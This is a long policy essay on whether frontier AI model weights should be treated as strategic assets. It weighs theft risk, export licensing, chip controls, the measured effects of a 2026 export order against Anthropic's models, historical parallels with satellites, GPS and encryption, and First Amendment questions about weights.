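Even perfect security and the strictest licensing can deny rivals a model's abilities only until an equal model appears. If that takes seven months, the denial lasts seven months, or three if thieves take the weights after three. Published estimates of the time until an equal appears run from four months, for general ability, to ten months, the longest estimate on private tests in *How far behind are open models?*

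Nobody knows L in advance, so it is better to treat a leak as a risk that recurs each month. If the monthly chance is 5 percent, the probability that the weights stay safe is 0.95 through the first month, 0.95 × 0.95 through the second, and so on. Adding these probabilities over the seven months gives an expected 5.7 months of denial. The 20, 5 and 1 percent figures below are assumptions, since no public evidence establishes the real monthly chance.

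| Chance of a leak each month | Equal after 4 months | Equal after 7 months | Equal after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

If an equal model is seven months away, cutting the risk of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent gains one month, while cutting it from 20 percent to 1 percent gains about three and a half. The case for spending heavily on security is therefore strongest if the companies' present defences are as bad as their harshest critics believe.

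The same method can estimate the value of requiring an export licence. Suppose a developer keeps its weights in one data centre with a 1 percent monthly risk and wants to install copies with four foreign hosts, each equally secure. Using all five sites would raise the total risk to about 4.9 percent a month. A government that refused all four licences would keep the weights from rivals for about one more month, but the developer would lose four foreign customers. The gain would be larger if the hosts were less secure, which partly justifies the January 2025 rule's concern with who held the weights. A licence requirement gains nothing if the developer does not want to place copies abroad.

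Ownership changes L only if the state guards the weights better than the company would, and it does not change E. Secrecy might lengthen E a little if it kept training methods, as well as weights, from spreading. At most, any of these measures can extend denial from what a closed-weight company already achieves alone to the limit that E sets.

The calculation starts from release day, but a developer may use a model internally for some time before then. A thief who took the model on its first day of internal use would gain those months too, so with two months of internal use and an E of seven, the theft would be worth up to nine months. Any security standard should therefore apply from the end of training. Licensing rules that take effect when a company sells or ships a model come too late to cover internal use.

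### Whether a short lead can be decisive

Supporters can accept all these numbers and still argue that a lead of a few months is enough. Before models like Mythos Preview spread, Anthropic gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, by Fasano and colleagues' count. If a hostile intelligence service had held the weights from the start, it could have looked for the same flaws at the same time. However, Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI now finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, a longer lead helps mainly where defenders have the staff to use it. An attacker can benefit from a lead even after it ends, because a spy who steals documents in month three still has them when the rival catches up in month seven.

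A more ambitious version holds that AI will speed up AI research, so that whoever leads by a few months will pull further ahead. Recent progress gives this some support. On Epoch AI's index, the best closed score rose by about 9 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. It rose by another 15, to 174, by early November, when Bogaart and colleagues reported the record set by Claude Fable 5.2. The rate more than doubled, though index points may not be equal steps in ability. If the rate stays that high, a rival that remains the same number of months behind will fall further behind in ability, and each month of keeping weights from rivals will matter more than it did a year ago.

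If leads compounded, the lag in months should be growing, but the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The British hacking figures fell over roughly the same period. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. The lag could still grow sharply once AI does most of the research by itself. But that possibility supports guarding weights inside the laboratory much more than licensing finished products, because the model that speeds up research is the one the company has not released.

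### What chip controls add

Stolen weights are more useful to a state with plenty of chips, though espionage needs few. UK AISI paid roughly $85 for a full 100-million-token run of Claude Opus 4.6 through its simulated network. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost $850,000, which any intelligence service can afford, so limits on chip sales would hardly hinder espionage with stolen weights. A state that wanted to run the model across its economy, or use it to automate research, would need computing power comparable to the developer's. China has about a tenth of the chips sold since 2022, so it would have to take most of that capacity from its own developers.

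Chip controls can also lengthen E, which no control on weights can do. Ahmed lists these controls, along with the immaturity of China's own chips and the crackdown on distillation, as reasons the lag could reach nine months. If these factors together raised E from six months to nine, every closed American model would gain up to three more months of denial, whether or not the law treated its weights as a strategic asset. The estimate for Kimi K2.5 is a reason for caution, since Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with far less compute. New capacity worldwide now grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a country that cannot buy the newest chips falls steadily behind in total computing power, and stolen weights do not make up for that.

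## Effects on users, allies and the spread of AI

A few months of denial are worthwhile only if they do more good than harm, which is premise 5 of the argument for strategic status. The June 2026 order provides the first evidence on the harm, because it cut off foreign companies, allied governments and people who defend computer networks all at once. It also bears on a theory of national power that Jeffrey Ding, who co-developed the strategic-asset formula, set out in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

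### Adoption and national power

Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its economy fastest becomes the most productive, and that its economic lead later supports its military strength. These technologies improve work in almost every industry, but they pay off slowly because firms first have to redesign their factories and retrain their staff. Ding thinks the speed depends heavily on how many ordinary engineers a country trains. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, contrasts his view with the usual one, that a country becomes dominant through a near-monopoly on innovation in a few leading industries.

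In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through more industries and became the richer power. In the 1980s Japanese firms overtook American firms in consumer electronics and memory chips. Many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy, but American firms used computers more widely.

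Ding's theory implies that a country gains more from having millions of firms use a good frontier model than from being the only one with the best model. However, the theory is about adoption inside a country's own borders. If a bank in Madrid works faster with Claude, Spain becomes more productive, but an American rule that cuts off the bank does not by itself slow adoption in the United States. Taken alone, the theory could even support denying AI to a rival, since the rival's economy would adopt it more slowly.

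Restrictions harm the state that imposes them in other ways. Foreign customers help pay for the next model, and foreign firms build tools on American models, which Americans can then use too. American laboratories also depend on the skills of foreigners. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the research group MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and they say up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. The June 2026 order also directly slowed adoption at home, because Anthropic had to switch the models off for Americans as well.

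On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said that in his book he asks how technology would have produced Britain's rise if it was the driving force, and that he does not offer a complete explanation of that rise. His cases also unfold over decades, so they have little bearing on the hacking advantage in premise 1, which lasts months.

### Measured effects of the shutdown

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measures what users lost in the shutdown. It compares 297 developers who used Fable 5 in the three days before the shutdown with 8,908 who used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 throughout. Fable 5 had scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a standard coding test. Hua counted pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) and checked how many the project accepted within a week.

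Losing access to Fable 5 made almost no difference. Hua estimates that access raised the acceptance rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −1.4 to 4.3 points. The developers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out.

The acceptance rate is a crude measure. Projects had accepted about 93 percent of these developers' work before Fable 5 existed, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers accepted their own changes 95 percent of the time, so the rate is weak evidence of whether the code was good. The developers also had another strong American model to fall back on. The result applies to an order that removed one company's top models for 18 days, and it would be a poor guide to the harm of cutting a country off from all American models.

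After access returned, 27 percent of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, down from 82 percent before the shutdown. Distrust may explain part of the drop, but Anthropic had also changed the terms of access. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), one commentator's tally of the shutdown's effects, lists a cap on weekly use and a move to paid credits after 7 July, a date within the two weeks that Hua measured.

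The same tally tracks traffic on OpenRouter. The table groups its weekly figures, which are percentages of all tokens.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |

Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 came out within days of the order, probably gained share mainly from other Chinese companies, although the commentator concludes that it took most of the share Anthropic lost. The five Chinese developers together had 66.8 percent of the traffic in the first week and 65.8 percent in the last. Total traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens a week to 32 trillion, so Anthropic's own traffic rose by more than a fifth between the week before Fable 5 came out and the last week of June,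 when the model was still off.

American firms were moving to Chinese models well before June. Quartz (2026) reports that they sent more than 30 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February, up from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025. An OpenRouter analyst said Chinese open models were priced 60 to 90 percent below the top American ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the share had reached a record 58 percent by mid-July. Fable 5 had been back for two weeks by then, so the shutdown could have contributed only by damaging trust.

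OpenRouter attracts developers who switch models easily, so its data overstate how far businesses in general have moved. Fortune (2026) also published figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Among Ramp customers that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July. The increase is small, and it too began before the order.

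### Predictions of commercial harm

Analysts had expected much worse. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that "you can't rely on something that could be switched off". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research centre in Washington, said export controls always encourage other suppliers, just as China's limits on rare earths had led other countries to look for their own supplies. Gordon's *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026) quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who expected companies and governments to explore models from Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere and China.

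Shares in Z.ai rose by more than 30 percent in Hong Kong on the Monday after the order, though the company had also just released GLM-5.2, which may explain part of the rise. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the new releases from Z.ai, the city of Rio de Janeiro and Japan's Sakana as responses to the order. This is plausible for the marketing, since Sakana advertised its model as free of export-control risk, but training a large model takes longer than a weekend. *Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that two of the rival open models released that week were already on their way before the order.

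FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated the damage while the models were still off. Its central forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, partly because Anthropic's coding product ran on older models that the order did not affect. The forecast changed most at the pessimistic end. Its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 fell from about 88 to 78 percent. Anthropic priced its share offering on 18 November 2026, about four weeks before the forecast's central date.

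The successful share sale does not prove that the order was harmless, because Anthropic might have done better without it. It does rule out the more dramatic predictions about an 18-day shutdown. A longer shutdown could have different effects, and so could a second one, because companies that treated the first as an accident would then have to plan for further shutdowns.

### Allied governments and network defenders

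Governments were angrier than customers. The leaders of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, met in Evian, France, a few days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy American models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but Washington refused. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the G7's other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" status that would restore their access.

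Purchasing changed less than the speeches suggest. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that the French government announced, four days after the order, that its civil service would use a tool built on Mistral's models. Given how quickly it was ready, the tool was presumably already in preparation before the order. France also said that its domestic intelligence agency would replace software from the American company Palantir, but Palantir replied that its contract remained in force. Mistral was in talks to nearly double its valuation to €20 billion, but Bloomberg had reported those talks before the order. Cohere said it had a "huge" number of enquiries, which may not become sales.

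Some allies looked for a different American supplier. Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. The founder of the South Korean AI company Upstage called AI a "strategic national asset", the phrase American officials use to justify restricting it.

The order also affected people who search software for flaws to fix them. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to Mythos Preview, the earlier version. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had negotiated access to Mythos 5 only in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. More than 100 senior American and allied security experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

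*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, reports that Mozilla's Firefox browser team used Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in a single release. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and volunteers and companies had repaired 97 of them, about 6 percent. An 18-day pause in finding new flaws therefore probably did little harm, because defenders already had some 1,500 waiting for repair.

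No public estimate shows how many attacks the pause allowed or prevented. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank on relations with Europe, calls the order irrelevant to security because at least four other countries have hacking abilities close to those of the United States. His argument is stronger against the order than against all controls, since an intelligence service that already hacks well can still gain from a better tool. Woodward and Rogoyski raise the more general problem that defenders who obey a licensing rule lose the model, while attackers can use open weights or accounts in false names. They think an ally could be left without frontier models for defence and still be attacked with models that are nearly as capable.

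### Satellites after 1999

The United States has previously restricted exports of a commercial technology that it dominated. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built communications satellite on board. American engineers helped review the failure, and members of Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles. An October 1998 law moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list, starting in March 1999. American companies then needed the same kind of licence to sell a television satellite to a NATO ally as to sell a weapon, and often needed approval before discussing the design.

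Critics of the rule usually quote a fall in the American share of the world satellite market from about 83 percent before the change to about 50 percent in the mid-2000s. Others quote a fall from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The final figures differ by 25 points, which shows how much the result depends on the years chosen and on whether someone counts satellites or revenue. Buyers worldwide ordered only about twenty large commercial satellites in a typical year, so losing two contracts could lower the American share by ten points.

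Other things changed besides the rule. The telecoms crash after 2000 cut demand, and European makers had been catching up with help from their governments. The best evidence that the rule itself mattered is that Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, sold satellites designed without the American parts that the rule covered, and Chinese rockets launched them. Buyers would have had little reason to ask for such a design if American licences had been easy to get.

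Congress let the president reverse the transfer in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce list in November 2014, although the ban on exports to China stayed. By then the American industry had spent fifteen years under a rule that treated France much like any other foreign buyer. The June 2026 order had the same fault. Its commercial effect is hard to measure for a similar reason, because a cheap new Chinese model arrived in the same week.

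### The power to blur GPS

Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, so that a position could be wrong by up to 100 metres. It then stopped but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone led allies and rivals to build their own satellite navigation systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

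European governments approved their system, Galileo, in 2002 over American objections. In 2007 Washington announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal, but Europe kept building Galileo, which began offering services in December 2016. Russia's GLONASS, which had decayed after the Soviet collapse, returned to its full 24 satellites in 2011. China completed the worldwide version of BeiDou in 2020.

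Distrust of Washington was only one motive for building alternatives to GPS. Russia and China wanted navigation for their own weapons whatever the Americans promised, and European governments wanted work for their space companies. Galileo is the most relevant case for AI because its builders were allies who paid for a duplicate system even though they had no plan to fight the United States.

Galileo, Europe's duplicate of GPS, did not drive GPS out of use. An ordinary phone now combines signals from several systems, so the United States kept its users but lost its monopoly and the leverage that came with it. Allies can leave American AI much faster than they could leave GPS. Galileo took fourteen years from approval to first service, while a company that lost access to Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2 within a week. But staying independent costs more in AI, because a navigation satellite works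 for a decade or more, while a country that wants its own frontier model has to pay every year to keep it at the frontier.

### Options for middle powers

No country outside the United States and China seems likely to train its own frontier models soon. Woodward and Rogoyski list cheaper ways to limit the damage from a cutoff. The table adds how exposed a country would remain under each one.

| Option | Indicative cost | What can still go wrong |
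|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to American models | Political concessions | A later government breaks the promise |
| Running models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chips come from abroad and the model ages |
| Adapting an open model to local languages | Under $10 million per model | The publisher stops releasing new versions |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The country still needs a model to test |
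| Pooled computing centres | Up to €200 billion for the EU's programme | Members disagree over who gets the capacity |

Guaranteed access is the least expensive option, but it may restrict a country's freedom the most. The United Arab Emirates got its framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Britain, which had nothing comparable to offer, asked for an exemption and did not get one. Other countries have more to bargain with. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed that middle powers use such advantages together.

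Running a model domestically protects a government against a cutoff. At the price Hyperstack charged to run Kimi K3, $100 million a year would rent about 180 installations. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for each, twice what Hyperstack used, so the number might be about 90. This could serve ministries and power companies, though not a whole economy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a foreign hosting service can close as easily as Anthropic's did, and to practise switching to their own copies. Many countries could not do even this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a survey of why restrictions may backfire, uses the term "Compute Desert" for places with no suitable chips.

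Anyone who adopts an open model also takes on its maker's choices. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese model that denies the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Developers can retrain such a model, but their tests cover only the topics they thought of, so passing them does not show that every unwanted behaviour or hidden backdoor is gone. Without the training data, which publishers rarely release, a country that adapts the model could not rebuild it.

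Pooling lets small countries share costs. The EU's InvestAI programme first planned four or five centres of about 100,000 chips each. In November 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven centres for about €30 billion. One American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 chips. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry.

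Much of the money for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself, goes to American firms anyway. By CNAS's count, about 70 percent of these projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips. This dependence weakens the comparison with GPS, because Europe's alternative, Galileo, uses European satellites. It also gives Washington a second way to apply pressure if it ever wants one.

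Governments can also reduce the harm from a cutoff by fixing their own systems first. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues for prioritizing spending on faster repairs and stronger networks over ever-tighter access rules. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that, for a poorer country, spending on basic security almost certainly gives more protection today than spending the same money on training a model.

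### Promoting exports and controlling them

The order also conflicted with another of the administration's policies. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. It directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, which the government could support with loans and guarantees. The reasoning, that countries which build their economies on American technology will keep buying it, is close to Ding's but applied abroad.

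The packages must comply with American export controls. After June 2026, foreign buyers had to consider that the department promoting a package could switch off its models with a letter, without publishing a reason. The R Street Institute calls the Anthropic order an advertisement for sovereign alternatives. It argues that export controls lose legitimacy when they look arbitrary, which is a particular problem for a country trying to sell its AI everywhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

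Officials can answer that promotion and control are compatible, since the United States sells fighter jets to its allies and refuses them to its rivals. The comparison works for chips and for weights that a host installs abroad, because the seller can know who the buyer is, but it works less well for a chat service with hundreds of millions of users. A country that buys fighters also negotiates the terms before it pays, while Anthropic's customers learned the terms when the service stopped.

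### Exemptions and published criteria

Supporters of control can fairly answer most of this evidence by saying that the harm came from how the Commerce Department acted and that a better rule would not cause it. A new rule could keep the January 2025 rule's exemption for allied hosts and its free access to American-hosted models, publish the tests that make a model dangerous, and give notice before a cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski, who criticise the June order, recommend much of this, along with a guarantee that allied security agencies keep their access when ordinary users lose it. The German Marshall Fund wants a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes early, because existing export-control bodies need consensus and update their lists slowly.

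Such a rule would probably have prevented most of the damage in June. The British would not have needed to ask for an exemption, and ENISA would have kept its access. Anthropic's policy now lets it collect information on customers' citizenship, so it could also apply a narrower order without cutting off everyone.

Allies would have to believe the promise of an exemption. Europe kept building Galileo after the United States gave up the ability to deliberately make GPS less accurate, and an exemption that one Commerce Secretary grants by letter is easier to reverse than a satellite design. An exemption in a statute, or in a treaty with a notice period, would be more credible, but Congress has not yet passed even its bill on remote access.

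The second problem is that the control would then do little. Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse to sell in China, so if the rule also exempts allies, the ordinary users it still affects are mostly in countries that are neither allies nor rivals, such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. The January 2025 rule left all three off its allied list. Price matters a great deal to customers there, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 for a million tokens of output when Fable 5 cost $50. A licence requirement for such countries would therefore push customers towards Chinese models where those models already compete best. A ban on military and intelligence users, with checks on bulk buyers, would do much less harm and would target the uses for which the security argument is strongest.

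## Effects on open models and research

Most of the Chinese models that those customers would use instead have open weights. A government that wants to control such weights has to act before the developer publishes them, or find something else it can still control afterwards. Its decision also affects scientists who need the weights themselves because they cannot do their work by sending prompts to someone else's server.

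### After publication

To recall a published file, a government would have to find every copy. The US State Department tried something close to a recall in May 2013, after a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted plans for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Officials told the group to take the plans down because posting them might be an unlicensed arms export, and the group complied. But people had already downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

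American export rules do not cover published information, so they do not apply to open weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of a published model, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Besides the file, a user needs chips, and often a company to host the model or engineers to adapt it. Chip controls could hinder someone running a model as large as Kimi K3, but not someone running a small model on a laptop. A government can forbid its citizens to help a foreign army retrain a model, and it can forbid its cloud companies to host one, though users can then switch to a foreign host. A foreign intelligence agency with its own chips and engineers could ignore all of these measures.

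In the summer of 2026 American officials were also considering action against the publishers. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it all but certain that the administration would put several Chinese firms on the Entity List, in order to shield the money behind America's frontier models. Exporters need a licence to supply a company on that list, but Americans can still download whatever the company gives away. BIS listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company still later published GLM-5.3.

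### When encryption was a munition

The United States has tried before to license software that anyone could copy for free. Until 1996 the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, along with tanks and missiles, because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Anyone who sent encryption software abroad needed an arms export licence, and the department counted posting it on the internet as an export.

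In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Printed books were exempt from the export controls, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it.

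The rules also weakened American products. Netscape made a web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. A 40-bit key has only about a trillion possible values, and in August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days by trying them on idle computers. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-strength keys, which let attackers trick some modern browsers into using them.

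Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish it. The department told him it was a munition. He sued in 1995, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain their methods to one another. She also struck down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. After President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's list, she struck down that department's rules too.

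A federal appeals court upheld her decision in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority objected mainly to the procedure. Officials could refuse a licence on almost any national security ground, cases referred to the president had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

That ruling never became binding precedent, because the court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. By then the government had announced plans to relax the rules, partly because American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors. From January 2000 anyone could post encryption source code online after sending BIS its web address, and companies could sell ordinary products with keys of any length to most of the world. Another appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide how much. Bernstein's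 case ended in 2003 without a ruling on whether the relaxed rules were constitutional.

Corgea, a software security company, sees the June 2026 order as a successor to the encryption export rules of the 1990s and thinks that export controls mostly constrain the people who least need stopping. That is a fair account of the encryption rules, because a competent programmer anywhere could write a strong encryption program from published papers. Frontier weights are much harder to replace, so a control on closed weights can keep a capability from others for some months, which the encryption rules could not do.

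Encryption and AI models also differ in who benefits when they spread. Strong encryption mainly protects its users and made online banking possible, though police and intelligence agencies lost some of their wiretaps. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so its spread could do more harm. The commercial comparison is closer. When American companies offered deliberately weakened encryption abroad in the 1990s, foreign customers looked for other suppliers, and American developers who sold them weaker models would probably lose customers too.

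### Whether weights are speech

If publishing weights is speech, the First Amendment limits the government's power to require a licence first. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. The size of the files supports him. A printout of Kimi K3, at 3,000 characters a page and two characters per byte, would run to about a billion pages, and nobody could learn what the model does by reading it.

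Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law against sending dangerous weights would regulate what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. In 2001, for example, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, although it accepted that the program was speech.

Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of human expression and so have a clear claim to count as pure speech. The government would then have to show that a restriction served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Bartholdi, 2026) makes a related case for protecting what models produce, based on the public's right to receive information and on developers' editorial choices about training data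 and guardrails. Even if Bartholdi is right about a model's answers, a court could still let the government restrict its weights.

In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also ask whether weights are protected expression, which no court seems to have settled. The outcome may depend on how a developer shares them. A company that sends closed weights to a data centre in Abu Dhabi under contract is delivering a product, while a laboratory that posts its weights for anyone to study has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. The First Amendment clearly protects the research paper published alongside the weights, so the American government would find it harder to restrict published training methods, which China's draft covers, than to restrict the weights.

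If a court decided that weights were partly speech and partly machinery, it would probably apply the intermediate test from the DVD case. The government's purpose would have to be unrelated to suppressing ideas, and keeping a hacking tool from a foreign army would meet that requirement. The government would also have to show that the restriction would materially reduce a real harm, which would be difficult once foreigners could download an equally good model. So the months of denial that premise 4 requires would also matter in court.

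A ban on Chinese open models would raise a First Amendment problem, because Americans have a right to receive foreign speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. In January 2025 the Court upheld the law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned, but mainly because the app collected data on its American users. A model that an American company runs on its own servers need not send data to China, so the government would need another reason for a ban, such as the risk of hidden backdoors.

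### Safeguards in a licensing law

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections. These protections would make a law more likely to survive a court challenge and would be useful even if weights turned out not to be speech.

American courts developed the main protections in censorship cases. In a 1965 case on film licensing, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves to block a film, and to prove there that it was unprotected. In other cases, courts have required clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence merely because they dislike the applicant. A law on weights could list the dangerous abilities that justify refusal, set a deadline of perhaps 30 days, allow publication if the government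 missed it, and make the government justify any refusal before a judge.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic met none of these requirements, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. A company could still claim that an order was unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers, as Legion LegalTech did.

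Officials would object that a judge cannot easily assess classified evidence about a model, and that 30 days may be too short for proper tests. Courts already review classified evidence in private, and a law could allow one extension. A firm deadline matters more for open weights than for most exports, because a model may no longer be worth publishing after its developer has waited six months for permission.

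The government may also need a new law before it can act. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it few ways to regulate open-weight models. In 2022, the Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The Commerce Department would have trouble showing that a statute that does not restrict published information lets it forbid publication.

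### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the Biden administration's telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence about their risks and build the capacity to respond. One of its objections was that people were already making sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with models far too small to meet the proposed definition of a dangerous model. It also pointed out that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing. That September California's governor vetoed a state safety bill, SB 1047, that many open-source developers feared would make them liable for what others did with their models.

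The Trump administration moved from tolerating open weights to promoting them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to encourage open models but left developers to decide whether to publish. The plan also gave a strategic reason, which *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, summarises as "geostrategic value". If companies and universities around the world build on American weights, American methods may become the standard. On this view, weights are an asset because they are given away, which is the opposite of the reasoning behind the June 2026 order. Two weeks after the plan came out, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

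After Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service in July 2026, some American officials suggested export controls and other limits on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, Tech Policy Press reports. More than 200 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that modified versions of published weights are hard to trace, but argued that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot see, and that network defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories include cloud companies and chipmakers that profit when customers run their own models.

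Masnick (2026), a critic of the proposed limits, reports that Nvidia organised the letter and that OpenAI and Google signed it only after their absence attracted attention. Anthropic did not sign, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the company opposes a general ban. Masnick thinks the limits Anthropic would accept amount to banning what makes open models useful.

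The White House briefed AI companies on its voluntary testing framework on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the framework would exempt open models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cites American press reports that the review covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Review is most useful before a release that nobody can reverse, as with open models, so exempting them makes little sense on security grounds. The exemption makes more sense as a way to help American open models compete with Chinese ones.

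Two weeks later the White House listed 15 technologies as critical to national security, and open-weight AI was not among them (Stan 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Officials had not given open weights this status even while promoting and worrying about them, though the omission does not mean they thought open weights unimportant.

By autumn the debate had turned to how a ban might work. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. CNAS raised the same concern about sovereignty in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. In 2026 the risk that publishers would stop releasing new versions came from both Washington and Beijing.

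Much of what people were debating had not become law by early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| American licence to publish weights | Not law; the repealed 2025 control exempted open weights |
| American government tests of open models before release | Not required; the voluntary review exempts them |
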